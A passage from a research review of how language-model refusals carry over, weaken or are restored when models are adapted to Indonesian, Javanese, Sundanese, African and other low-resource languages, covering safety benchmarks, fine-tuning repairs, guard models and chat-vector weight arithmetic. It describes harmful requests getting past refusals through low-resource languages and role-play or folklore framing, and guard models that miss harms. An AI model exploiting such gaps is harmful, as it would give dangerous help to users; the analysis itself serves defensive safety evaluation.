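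The two models in each pair share a design and much of their pretraining, so a large gap between their scores probably comes from something the adapting developer did. The comparison cannot show which step caused it. *SEA-LION* describes continued pretraining, several stages of instruction tuning and alignment, and model merging, any of which could have changed the score.

Azmi and colleagues tested the upstream developers' chat models, but GoTo may have started from Gemma's base model. If so, the 19.3% reflects how much safety GoTo's own instruction data supplied and is not evidence about whether adaptation destroys refusals. Finding the cause would require testing the model at each step, from the upstream base and chat models through continued pretraining to the finished release, with the same prompts and judge.

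Still, the pairs show that adaptation doesn't always make a model less safe. They also suggest that the upstream model's safety is a poor guide to the adapted model's. Gemma was the safest of the three general models and Llama the least safe, yet SEA-LION, made from Llama, was safer than SahabatAI, made from Gemma. SeaLLMs v3 7B, another Southeast Asian model, gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of the prompts, compared with 11.6% for GPT-4o.

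### The same prompts in Javanese and Sundanese

SahabatAI's unsafe rate was 13.6% in formal Indonesian, 19.8% in colloquial Indonesian, 26.6% in Javanese and 34.8% in Sundanese. SEA-LION's rate rose from 11.0% in formal Indonesian to about 25% in both Javanese and Sundanese. Every prompt appears in each language, so a model's answers to the same prompt can be compared across languages. Of the 174 Sundanese prompts that SahabatAI answered unsafely, it answered 121 safely in formal Indonesian. It evidently had some ability to handle these requests safely, but that ability did not carry over to Sundanese.

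Sailor2 followed a different pattern, with a rate of 40.2% in formal Indonesian, 39.2% in Javanese and 35.6% in Sundanese. Its failures also overlapped more across languages than SahabatAI's did. The most natural explanation is that Sailor2's safety training was weak overall, so little of it could be lost in moving from one language to another.

Rates do not always rise steeply in the local languages. GPT-4o's rate rose from 9.2% in formal Indonesian to 11.6% in Sundanese, although it was judging its own answers. The rate for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which did not have that advantage, rose from 7.2% to 13.6%.

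Azmi and colleagues did not test Gemma, Llama or Qwen in Javanese or Sundanese, reasoning that these models do not support the languages. That is reasonable for a benchmark but unfortunate here, because it leaves out the comparison between regional models and their base models in the languages where the regional models should be most useful. A developer choosing between SahabatAI and plain Gemma for Sundanese speakers, for example, has no score for Gemma.

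### A cheap repair in formal Indonesian

Azmi and colleagues then tried to make the regional models safer. They had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each of the 2,014 prompts that were not in the second set. They instructed it to reject prejudice firmly or decline the request, and to give its reasons in either case. They set aside a fifth of the examples for validation, which left about 1,600 for training, all in formal Indonesian.

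The training was light, using LoRA with rank 4 and a single pass through the data. Azmi and colleagues first repaired Sailor2, because it had the highest unsafe rate, and later added SEA-LION and SeaLLMs. The table gives the number of unsafe answers out of 500 before and after this training.

| Model | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor2 | 201 → 35 | 164 → 29 | 196 → 45 | 178 → 45 |
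| SEA-LION v3 | 55 → 17 | 70 → 21 | 125 → 55 | 129 → 71 |
| SeaLLMs v3 | 36 → 29 | 46 → 14 | 70 → 35 | not tested |

Every change is statistically significant except the one for SeaLLMs in formal Indonesian. The improvement in Javanese and Sundanese is the most useful result for developers who adapt models, because the training set contained neither language. It suggests that developers can write safety data in a national language, for which annotators are easier to find, and get some benefit in related local languages.

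The benefit varies by language. The repair reduced SEA-LION's unsafe answers by 69% in formal Indonesian, 56% in Javanese and 45% in Sundanese. Afterwards, the model was still unsafe on 14% of Sundanese prompts, about four times its rate in formal Indonesian, up from a little over twice before the repair. These languages all belong to the same family, and the models already had some command of each, so the result gives much less reason to expect that Indonesian safety data would help in an unrelated language such as Thai.

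The repair also worked better on some harms than on others. In formal Indonesian, Sailor2's unsafe answers to malicious requests fell from 39 to 1, and those that risked exposing private or sensitive information fell from 36 to 0. Unsafe answers on misinformation fell only from 33 to 15. This makes sense, since a few hundred examples can teach a model to decline a type of request but cannot give it the facts it needs to correct a false claim.

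Sailor2's general ability barely changed. On six Indonesian benchmarks covering school exams, professional exams, proverbs and everyday reasoning, its largest loss was 0.9 points, compared with 2.8 for SEA-LION. These benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, so a model can do well on them and still refuse ordinary requests in conversation.

The main gap in the experiment is that it cannot show whether the repaired models also refuse harmless questions, because every prompt in the training and test sets is harmful and the training answers are all cautious. Azmi and colleagues acknowledge this. They also did not test adversarial prompts, which are designed to get around refusals. Testing the models on harmless questions about the same subjects, like the paired prompts in AfriGuard, would show whether they still help people who want to learn about Kejawen, a Javanese spiritual tradition,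 or about a separatist conflict.

Part of the improvement also comes from the study's design. The training and test prompts came from the same pool, so they share authors, topics and phrasing. GPT-4o both wrote the training answers and judged the results, and it may favour answers that resemble its own. Training on those answers might also have made Sailor2's responses shorter, leaving less for GPT-4o to flag. These factors are unlikely to explain a drop from 201 to 35, but a developer who repeats the training and tests it on prompts from another source should expect a smaller gain.

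Even so, the repair has a practical advantage over DER and SafeAnchor, which must run during adaptation. Azmi and colleagues needed only the finished model and a set of examples, so someone other than the developer who adapted the model can make the repair. They did not test whether the new refusals persist after another round of training on harmless data.

### SEA-LION on cultural prompts from seven countries

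*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider area, with prompts in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese, each with an English version. The general part of the benchmark has prompts translated from three English safety sets. For another part, native speakers wrote pairs of safe and harmful prompts on local subjects such as festivals, museums and public figures. The last part is based on lists of things people should not do in each country. Its prompts ask for instructions for doing them, or for articles that encourage them or present them as acceptable.

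The benchmark was built mainly to test guard models, but the paper also reports how often chat models answer safely. It compares three versions of SEA-LION with the general models they come from. The figures are the share of safe answers in the seven Southeast Asian languages, so higher is better.

| Model | Translated general prompts | Things not to do | Prompts by native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
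| Gemma 2 9B | 91.8% | 76.4% | 72.1% |
| SEA-LION v3 9B | 90.1% | 83.8% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6% | 83.0% | 70.9% |
| SEA-LION v3 70B | 94.2% | 90.8% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.2% | 88.8% | 84.7% |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 94.3% | 87.4% | 83.8% |

Both SEA-LION v3 models did clearly better than related models on cultural prompts. The 9B version is built on Gemma 2 9B, as is SahabatAI, which did much worse than Gemma on local subjects in the Indonesian test. The two results are not directly comparable because the prompts and judges differ, but they fit the view that the adapting developer's choices matter more than the upstream model.

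The 9B model was also 1.7 points less safe than Gemma on the translated general prompts. An average over all the prompts would hide this difference. Training on regional text can teach a model to recognize that a request is offensive in Thailand while making it slightly more likely to help with ordinary crime.

The advantage disappears in the newer v4, which scored about a point below Gemma 3 27B in every column. Gemma 3 did far better on cultural prompts than Gemma 2 had, so regional training may have had less to add. The comparison may also be biased, because Tasawong and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B to score cultural answers in the regional languages, so it graded its own answers against those of a model derived from it.

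The researchers conclude that the SEA-LION models are both safer and more willing to answer in cultural scenarios. The claim about willingness is doubtful. In the published figures, SEA-LION v3 9B has exactly the same response rates as two Llama models in all six test conditions, and the other two SEA-LION models have the same rates as each other. This is almost certainly a copying error. Without the true rates, readers can't tell whether SEA-LION gave safer answers or refused more often. Some of the researchers work at AI Singapore, which makes SEA-LION, although they published the unflattering result for v4.

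The labels were harder to agree on than those in English benchmarks. Four annotators labelled each prompt about things not to do, and they often disagreed. For example, some Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe and others did not. Tasawong and colleagues added a "sensitive" category for such cases, and it became the most common label for the prompts about things not to do. *IndoSafety* has no such category, so its unsafe rates rely on definite labels even for some disputed questions.

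### Regional knowledge and safety training

One explanation for the v3 results is that SEA-LION knows more about the region. Tasawong and colleagues tested this by using three models as guards, with and without an instruction to consider the relevant country's norms. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it ranked harmful prompts above acceptable ones. On the things-not-to-do prompts in regional languages, the instruction raised SEA-LION v4's score by 7.3 points but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's by 2.7 and GPT-4o's by 1.5.

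The researchers infer that an instruction about culture only helps a model that was trained on enough text about that culture. This is plausible, but the experiment omitted the obvious comparison, Gemma 3 27B with the same instruction. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 scored 65.3 and SEA-LION 64.7. Gemma 3 might have gained just as much with it, in which case the improvement would be due to Google's pretraining.

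Tasawong and colleagues add that SEA-LION achieved this despite never training on "the safety data", which could mean safety data in general or only the data in their benchmark. *SEA-LION* lists an alignment stage, but this often means training a model to give answers that people prefer, and safety may be a small part of it.

Other Singaporean researchers, most of them at GovTech, the government's technology agency, added safety training of their own. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained SEA-LION v2.1, an earlier version based on Llama 3 8B, to give fewer toxic answers in Singlish, the local variety of English. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates good answers, with two methods that learn from judgements. Direct preference optimisation needs pairs of answers with the better one marked, while Kahneman-Tversky optimisation needs only single answers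 marked as good or bad. Single judgements are easier to collect, which matters for a language with few annotators.

A developer can also leave the adapted model unchanged and put a guard model in front of it. Existing guards are weak on the prompts that regional developers care about. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B scored 95.7 on native speakers' prompts in the regional languages but only 47.4 on the things-not-to-do prompts. Part of the drop arises because half the prompts in the first group are harmful but only 22% in the second, so random guessing would score about 50 and 22. But the guard was still clearly much worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones in the second group.

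*SEA-Guard* (2026) offers guard models trained on generated examples specific to Southeast Asia, and reports that they detect regionally sensitive content better than earlier guards. Such a guard could screen requests to SahabatAI or Sailor2 without retraining either model. It would protect only people who use the model through a service that runs the guard, because anyone who downloads the model's weights can run it without the guard.

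## Models adapted to African languages: refusals that never carried over

For many African languages, the first question is whether the upstream model refused harmful requests in those languages at all. This comes before the question for the Indonesian models, which was how much safety each adapting developer kept or added.

The studies that Lemofouet and colleagues review give plenty of reason to doubt that refusals carry over to African languages. It is harder to establish why the refusals are missing. A model might not understand a Twi request well enough to see the harm in it, or it might understand the request and still not refuse. The difference matters to a developer adapting the model, because continued pretraining improves its understanding of the language. A model that didn't understand the request might start refusing as it learns the language, but one that already understood it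 would give harmful help more competently.

### A search for English refusals inside the model

As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Earlier work on chat models linked refusal to a single direction in the space of these numbers. Unlike harmless prompts, harmful ones shift the hidden state along that direction.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for the English refusal direction in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They used Google Translate to translate Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions a model should decline. Native speakers on the team corrected the translations and wrote a second version of each prompt in more natural local phrasing. The team calls the resulting dataset LoDNA.

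They took the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, at layer 16, about halfway through the network. Averaging these over the harmful English prompts and subtracting the average over safe English prompts gives the English refusal direction, r_en. The same subtraction with Twi prompts gives r_twi. The share of the English direction that the Twi one retains is

retained share = (r_en · r_twi) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

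where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If harmful Twi prompts shifted the hidden state exactly as harmful English ones do, the share would be 100%. If they shifted it in an unrelated direction, the share would be zero, and a shift in the opposite direction gives a negative number. For Swahili in Llama, the top of the fraction is 4.73 and the bottom is 17.32, which makes 27.3%.

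The table gives the retained share for the literal translations in three chat models.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the twelve figures are below 10%. The locally phrased prompts gave similar results, including 27.7% for Swahili in Llama. Taken at face value, these results mean that the models' internal reaction to a harmful request in Hausa has almost nothing in common with their reaction to one in English.

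Oppong and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 paper by Xinpeng Wang and four co-authors, which found that the refusal direction is universal across "safety-aligned languages". Both findings could be true. Languages in which a model has learned to refuse may well share a direction, but Oppong and colleagues point out that models of this size have had no explicit safety training in African languages.

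However, the low figures could simply reflect differences in where the safe prompts came from. The English ones came from a collection of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a corpus of translated text, and the Hausa and Swahili ones from the Aya Dataset. Subtracting the safe average from the harmful one is meant to isolate harm, but the result also includes every other difference between the two sets, such as length, topic and whether the text is a question. Those differences vary by language, so the retained share could be low even in a model that reliably refused harmful prompts in Twi.

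The ranking of the languages adds to this doubt. Twi has far less text online than Swahili, yet it is the only language with a positive share in all three models, while Swahili is negative in two. The plots of hidden states are also hard to interpret. Each African language forms its own cluster away from harmful English prompts, but the same pattern appears in AfriqueQwen-8B, which has had no safety training, so the clusters may show only that the models separate languages.

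Running the same calculation in Chinese or Spanish would have been an easy check. If the share were high there, the low figures for African languages would be much more convincing. Oppong and colleagues say that a suitable control would be a language with moderate resources and its own safety training, and that none exists among models of this size. But a well-resourced language would still have shown whether their method can detect a shared direction when there is one.

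### From hidden states to answers

Researchers cannot tell how often a model refuses from its hidden states alone, even if they measure them well. To establish that a direction in those states controls refusal, they have to add or remove it while the model runs and see whether the answers change. Oppong and colleagues did not do this, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

They did estimate the probability that each model would begin its answer with one of a list of standard refusals, in English or the target language, and it averaged about 1%. It is hard to tell how low that is, because they give no equivalent figure for English prompts and a model can refuse in words that are not on the list. The estimates also don't match the hidden-state results. Hausa had some of the lowest retained shares but the highest chance of a refusal, at 3.6%, compared with 0.2% for Swahili.

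The answers that native speakers read are more persuasive. Mistral declined in English to help find a buyer for stolen goods, but when asked in locally phrased Swahili, it agreed and started a list, so it evidently understood the request. Llama declined in Swahili to open a fake bank account however the request was phrased, which fits its unusually high retained share. Qwen2.5 answered a Twi request in French, saying the question seemed to be in Wolof. So even among models of similar size, refusals are sometimes missing because the model didn't understand the request, and sometimes missing even though it did.

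In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) measured refusals directly, though on a very small scale. The benchmark has 14 harmful requests in each of four Nigerian languages, with English counterparts, and the experiment tested only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers.

With 14 requests, one answer changes a rate by 7 points, so the order of the four languages means little. The gap between English and the rest is much larger, but the English requests were direct, while the others were framed as role play, folklore or historical research. Such framing can get past refusals in English too, so language alone cannot explain the gap. The scoring was also crude. Faruna detected refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot", which would miss a refusal written in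 Yoruba. He also counted most answers under 20 words as refusals, which could include short harmful answers.

Faruna also proposes a measure of lost refusals, 1 − R_L/R_EN, where R_L is the refusal rate in the other language and R_EN is the rate in English. For Igala, this gives 1 − 0.35/0.90, or 0.61. The published figure of 0.55 is instead the difference between the two rates.

Uneven refusals also occur outside Africa. In *IndicSafe*, the South Asian benchmark, the verdicts agreed across all 12 Indic languages for only 12.8% of prompts. Unanimity among 12 languages is a demanding test. If each language independently gave the usual verdict 84% of the time, they would all agree on only about 12% of prompts. Some of the disagreement must also come from the judge, GPT-4o, whose labels matched those of bilingual readers only moderately well. Even so, a developer cannot test a model in Hindi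 and assume that the verdict holds in Tamil.

### AfriqueQwen and Qwen on the same prompts

AfriGuard shows the effects of adaptation better because it includes adapted models and far more prompts. Its ten languages are Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Azime and colleagues used xAI's Grok 3 to generate scenarios set in the relevant countries, with two harmless and two harmful requests in English for each scenario. They chose Grok partly because other models' safeguards sometimes blocked scenarios on sensitive topics. Three native speakers per language checked the scenarios and labelled the requests, and annotators reviewed the machine translations. Each language has about 2,000 requests, half of them for testing.

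The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which requests were safe, but this partly reflects how the dataset was made. Azime and colleagues asked teams with lower agreement to review their labels before the final count. They had also instructed Grok to write requests that were either benign or "highly dangerous or illegal", so the set has few borderline cases like those the Thai annotators of *SEA-SafeguardBench* disagreed on.

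The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave each answer one score for how well it handled the risk and another for its language. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
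| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

AfriqueQwen3.5 4B handled risk better than Qwen3.5 4B in African languages, by 14.6 points, and worse in English, by 8 points. The two models were probably both derived from the same parent model, rather than one from the other, so these differences probably can't show whether adaptation added safety in African languages or removed it in English.

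In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) continue pretraining base models on about 26 billion tokens, mostly text in 20 African languages. To limit forgetting, they also include about a billion tokens each of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic, plus computer code and mathematics. They do no instruction tuning, noting that good instruction data for African languages is scarce. Their paper covers Qwen 3, the generation before Qwen3.5. For Qwen3.5, *AfriqueQwen3.5-9B-50Langs* (2026), a summary of the 9B model by the hosting company Featherless, describes continued pretraining on about 35.5 billion tokens in 50 African languages.

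The Qwen3.5 4B in the table, by contrast, is the chat model, which Qwen calls "post-trained". If the AfriqueLLM project followed its earlier recipe, AfriqueQwen started from the base model and never had the chat model's refusals. The version in AfriGuard is labelled "Inst", so someone presumably instruction-tuned it afterwards, but neither Yu and colleagues nor Azime and colleagues describe the data. Its English safety score of 70 is therefore a rough measure of how much safety that unknown data supplied.

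The shortfall in English is probably real, whatever its cause. AfriqueQwen's English and its grasp of local context were both slightly better than Qwen's, so clumsy writing cannot explain why it handled risk less well. For a Nigerian user who switches between Hausa and English, AfriqueQwen would be safer than Qwen in Hausa but less safe in English.

Even less is known about Sunflower, the Ugandan model family. According to the model card, *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, Sunbird adapted Qwen3.5 9B to 67 African languages through continued pretraining and instruction tuning, then used reinforcement learning to reward translation quality, factual accuracy, following instructions and staying in the right language. The card mentions no reward for safety and no safety test. Its text names Qwen3.5-9B as the starting point, but the page's list of parent models gives the base version, so it is unclear whether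 the model ever had refusals. Rewarding it for following instructions without also rewarding justified refusals could have weakened any it had.

Azime and colleagues tested a larger Sunflower, with 27 billion parameters, but only on sorting requests into ten categories of risk. It scored 55% in African languages and 58% in English, which is good for such a hard task. The researchers did not score its answers, and the ability to name a risk is poor evidence that a model will refuse. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, for example, was the best open model at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, with an average score of 90.6%, yet it scored only 55.1 for handling them in African languages.

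### Garbled answers that pass for refusals

Part of that gap comes from limited language ability. A model can recognise a harmful request in Wolof but be unable to write a coherent refusal. It can also fail to recognise the request and produce gibberish. Azime and colleagues call the second case *incidental non-assistance*, meaning that the answer is harmless only because it is incoherent, irrelevant, incomplete or in the wrong language.

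Oppong and colleagues asked AfriqueQwen-8B, the older base model they examined, the same question about self-harm in English and in Twi. It answered the English version with a list of methods, but its reply to the Twi version was an invented Bible reference and a copy of the question. A researcher who recorded only harmful answers would have marked the model unsafe in English and safe in Twi.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in Hausa. It refuses 20, helps with 20 and garbles its answers to the other 60, so its unsafe response rate is 20%. After a developer improves its Hausa, it refuses 45, helps with 45 and garbles only 10. Its unsafe response rate has more than doubled, although it still refuses half of the requests it answers coherently. The original rate made the model look much safer than it was because garbled answers counted as safe.

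AfriGuard's scoring avoids this error by giving garbled answers a low safety score, but it creates the opposite problem when models are compared before and after adaptation. In the example, proper refusals rose from 20 to 45, so the adapted model would look safer, again without any change in its tendency to refuse. Its score would also rise on harmless requests, because the judge gives full marks for useful answers and a model with better Hausa can give them more often.

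AfriqueQwen's advantage over Qwen in African languages may therefore come mostly from better language ability. Its language score was 23.3 points higher, and its safety score was 14.6 points higher. The most informative figure would be the share of refusals among coherent answers to harmful requests, with garbled answers reported separately. Azime and colleagues had the judge sort answers into categories that would allow this calculation, but they published the results only as charts.

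Safety doesn't depend only on how well a model writes a language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote even worse in African languages than Llama 3.1 8B did, yet it scored about 15 points higher on safety. It may have refused clearly in English, which would be scored as safe but in the wrong language. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 for safety in African languages. The judge came from the same model family and may have scored it generously, but the result suggests that the gap can be nearly closed.

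Automatic refusal detectors can also be inaccurate in these languages. Azime and colleagues trained a detector on AfriGuard that scored over 90 out of 100, while an existing multilingual detector that didn't cover African languages scored under 70. Developers who rely on an off-the-shelf detector could easily misjudge whether their model refuses.

### Two attempts to repair AfriqueQwen

If a model never had the refusals, the developer has to teach them. Azime and colleagues tried this with AfriqueQwen3.5 4B and with Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere. They trained all the weights of each model for one pass through 46,306 examples, drawn from AfriGuard and a larger synthetic extension covering 40 countries. The examples paired harmless requests with useful answers and harmful requests with refusals.

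They tried two formats. In the plain one, the model learned to produce only the answer or refusal. In the structured one, it first had to write whether the request was safe and which category of risk it belonged to, and then respond. They thought making the decision explicit might improve it.

| Model and training | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages |
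|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, before | 50.5 | 70.5 | 39.4 |
| Plain format | 73.9 | 83.0 | 55.0 |
| Structured format | 38.5 | 65.0 | 19.1 |
| Tiny Aya Earth, before | 50.3 | 78.4 | 35.3 |
| Plain format | 68.7 | 84.4 | 47.3 |
| Structured format | 66.4 | 84.5 | 46.0 |

The plain format worked well for both models. AfriqueQwen gained 23.4 points in African languages and ended with a higher English score than the unadapted Qwen3.5 4B. Refusing everything could not explain these results, as it might for the Indonesian repair, because half of the requests were harmless and the judge penalised unjustified refusals.

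The structured format made AfriqueQwen worse on every measure, and its language score fell by half. Yet the same training improved its ability to name the category of risk. The reason isn't clear. Azime and colleagues noticed that the model kept opening its output with the safety label even when they asked for a single word, so it may have learned the format too rigidly. The labels alone can't explain the decline, since Tiny Aya also learned to write them and did nearly as well as with the plain format. The dataset size and training settings can't explain it either, since they were the same in AfriqueQwen's successful plain run.

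Azime and colleagues did not tune the settings or repeat the runs with different random seeds, so another attempt might give different results. A method that helps one small multilingual model can evidently damage another, so the practical lesson for developers is to begin with plain examples and test the result in the new language before release.

The repair succeeded, but it also lowered AfriqueQwen's score for cultural understanding in African languages from 58.2 to 47.8. Training on Grok's answers, which annotators had checked mainly for language and safety, may have made the model's style more generic. The repair's gains may also be somewhat inflated, because the same process produced both the training and the test requests. To check this, someone would need to test the repaired model on requests that local people wrote from scratch.

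### Guard models that can't read the language

A developer who does not want to retrain the main model can have a guard model screen requests, and sometimes answers, and block whatever it flags. The guard has its own weights, so changes to the main model cannot weaken it, even if continued pretraining has removed all of the main model's refusals.

Adapting the model also doesn't change the guard. Before a developer teaches a model Hausa, neither the model nor the guard can understand much of a harmful Hausa request. Afterwards, the model understands the request but the guard still doesn't. So the better the adaptation, the more the developer needs a guard that has been similarly adapted.

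Existing guard models are not close to this. Azime and colleagues tested how well Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, WildGuard, PolyGuard and DynaGuard tell safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed harms and false alarms. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or less, when random guessing would score about 50% because safe and unsafe requests were equally common. Size didn't help much, as the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma beat the 27-billion-parameter one.

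Llama Guard and WildGuard failed mostly by letting harmful requests through, while the other guards tended to flag harmless ones. Flagging harmless requests may be the more damaging failure for a clinic or a bank, because staff whose ordinary questions are blocked are likely to switch the guard off. The guards did even worse at naming the category of risk, with none averaging above 33%. That test was a little unfair, though, because they had learned different lists of categories.

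The poor scores are unsurprising given which languages the guards' developers set out to cover. Meta lists eight languages for Llama Guard 3, none of them native to Africa, and PolyGuard covers 17. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard builds on Qwen 3, a model family pretrained on 119 languages, but Yu and colleagues describe Qwen 3's official support for African languages as minimal. Azime and colleagues did not test Qwen3Guard, so a developer should measure how it performs in Hausa or Zulu before relying on it.

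Azime and colleagues also built a guard by training AfroXLMR on the AfriGuard data to label requests. AfroXLMR is a 270-million-parameter model that two members of the team had earlier helped adapt to African languages. The guard can be this small partly because it only classifies text. They report that it competes with models up to 30 times its size, although it still does better in English than in African languages. It could run on an ordinary computer, so it is a realistic option for organisations that cannot afford to run a second large model beside the first.

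The guard's main weakness is that it checks only the request. When gpt-oss-20b recommended toxic products in Hausa, the question looked innocent and the harm was in the answer, so a guard that checked only the question would have let the answer through. The guard's test requests also came from the same process as its training data and included few borderline cases, so it will probably do worse on real traffic than it did in testing.

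An adapted model might make a good guard. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B handled many harmful requests badly when answering them, but it identified them far better than any dedicated guard did. A developer could run one copy to label requests and another to answer them. This would take much more compute than the small guard, and the labelling copy would need its own tests after every round of training, because the adaptation would change its weights too.

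## Restoring refusals by adding or averaging weights

Most of the repairs described so far train a model on examples of refusals, which someone has to write or generate. Several teams have tried to avoid this work by using arithmetic on the models' weights to copy the upstream chat model's safety training into the adapted model. None of their methods needs safety examples in the new language.

### The chat vector

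Instruction tuning and safety fine-tuning turn a base model into a chat model by changing its weights. Subtracting the base weights from the chat weights isolates that change, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, named the chat vector. The adapting developer continues pretraining the base model on raw text in the new language, then adds the vector:

new chat model = adapted base model + (original chat model − original base model)

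The table works through this with four invented weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Original chat model | 0.55 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.80 |
| Chat vector (chat − base) | +0.05 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Adapted base model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| New chat model (adapted + vector) | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.13 | 0.60 |

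Here the language training mostly changed weights 2 and 4, and the chat training changed weights 1 and 3, so the new model keeps nearly all of both sets of changes. If the language training had instead raised weight 3 to 0.40, the sum would have been 0.15, which is close to the base model's value, so the two changes would have cancelled out.

Huang and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B, which they adapted to Traditional Chinese with 3.1 billion tokens of text. They gave each model the openings of web passages, many of them highly toxic, and automatically scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. The adapted base model averaged 0.16, and adding the vector reduced this to 0.07. Continuing pretraining from the chat model instead gave an average of 0.11, so adding the chat training afterwards worked better than starting with it. But this test doesn't show whether a model refuses harmful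 requests, because a model can continue a toxic passage politely and still explain how to commit fraud when asked.

### Why refusals might carry over, and when they should not

Adding the two sets of changes makes sense only if both start from the same weights. In two models with the same design but separate pretraining, the same weight may serve different purposes, so a vector from one would be little better than noise in the other. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, covers several methods that restore or strengthen safety by combining models that share starting weights.

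The adapted model must also recognise harm in the new language much as the chat model does in English. There is some evidence that models can do this. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) strengthens refusals by changing a model's weights along a "safety direction" found from its reactions to harmful and harmless prompts. A direction found with English prompts also increased refusals in Arabic, although the effect was weaker in one of the models.

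Refusals are harder to restore in low-resource languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three chat models in 23 languages and found that they refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The models still had an internal signal of harm in the low-resource languages, but it was weaker and often fell below the level at which they refuse. This is more encouraging than the near-total mismatch that Oppong and colleagues reported for African languages. If this finding is right, continued pretraining might strengthen the signal by improving the model's understanding, and the chat vector would then supply the refusal. If the signal stays weak, the model will often fail to refuse even with the chat vector added.

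The vector should also fail on harms that the upstream safety training never covered, since it can only transfer what the chat model learned. The more the language training changes the weights, the more likely it is to conflict with the vector.

The method is still in use, with mixed results. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) adapted two versions of Qwen3 to Cantonese and then added chat vectors to them. On its benchmarks, the 8B model scored 3.18% above the original chat model and the 30B model scored 2.55% below it, mainly because it did worse on English knowledge questions.

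### A direct test in Basque

*DIPLomA* (Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi, 2025) provides the best evidence that the vector carries refusals. The researchers added Llama's chat vector to a version of the Llama 3.1 8B base model that had already learned Basque from 531 million words of text, mixed with some English. A native speaker translated 100 harmful requests into Basque, and native speakers rated the model's answers.

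The researchers compared the result with the original chat model and with two models they had tuned on 261,000 machine-translated Basque instructions mixed with English ones. The figures are percentages. People rated the Basque answers, and GPT-4o rated the English ones.

| Model | Safe answers, Basque | Safe answers, English | Well-written answers, Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 chat model | 7 | 94 | 37 |
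| Llama 3.1 chat model, tuned on the instructions | 23 | 90 | 58 |
| Basque base model, tuned on the instructions | 5 | 15 | 76 |
| Basque base model plus chat vector | 55 | 94 | 79 |

The rise from 7% to 55% overstates the effect on refusals. Raters could label an answer "unassessable" if it was too incoherent to judge, and these answers did not count as safe. The original model wrote poor Basque, so many of its failures may have been incoherent answers.

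The last two rows make a fairer comparison. Both models began as the same Basque base model and ended up writing Basque about equally well, but one gave safe answers to 5% of the harmful requests and the other, which had the vector, to 55%. The vector must have carried over a good deal of the English safety training, since the two models' Basque was so similar in quality. The model with the vector also followed 69% of ordinary Basque instructions correctly, so it wasn't refusing everything. But it still failed to give a safe answer to 45 of the 100 harmful requests in Basque, compared with 6 in English.

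Developers who start from a base model risk the result in the third row, where training on a large, high-quality set of ordinary instructions produced a fluent assistant that almost never refused in either language.

Sarasua and colleagues repeated the experiment in two other languages. Safe answers rose from 21% to 86% in Welsh and from 26% to 79% in Swahili. These figures are less reliable because Google Translate produced the prompts and GPT-4o alone judged the answers. In Basque, GPT-4o had rated all four models 3 to 7 points safer than people did.

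The choice of upstream model seems to matter more than model size. Based on GPT-4o ratings, Gemma 2 2B with its own chat vector gave 85% safe answers in Basque, compared with 62% for the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Llama family, though, larger models did better, with 21% at 1 billion parameters and 44% at 3 billion.

A developer can also weaken the vector by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1. At 0.6, 88% of the Basque answers were well written, compared with 79% at full strength, but the model followed instructions less well. Sarasua and colleagues do not report how the weaker vector affected refusals. A developer who chooses the strength for fluency could lose some refusals without noticing.

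### ElChat, for chat models without a base model

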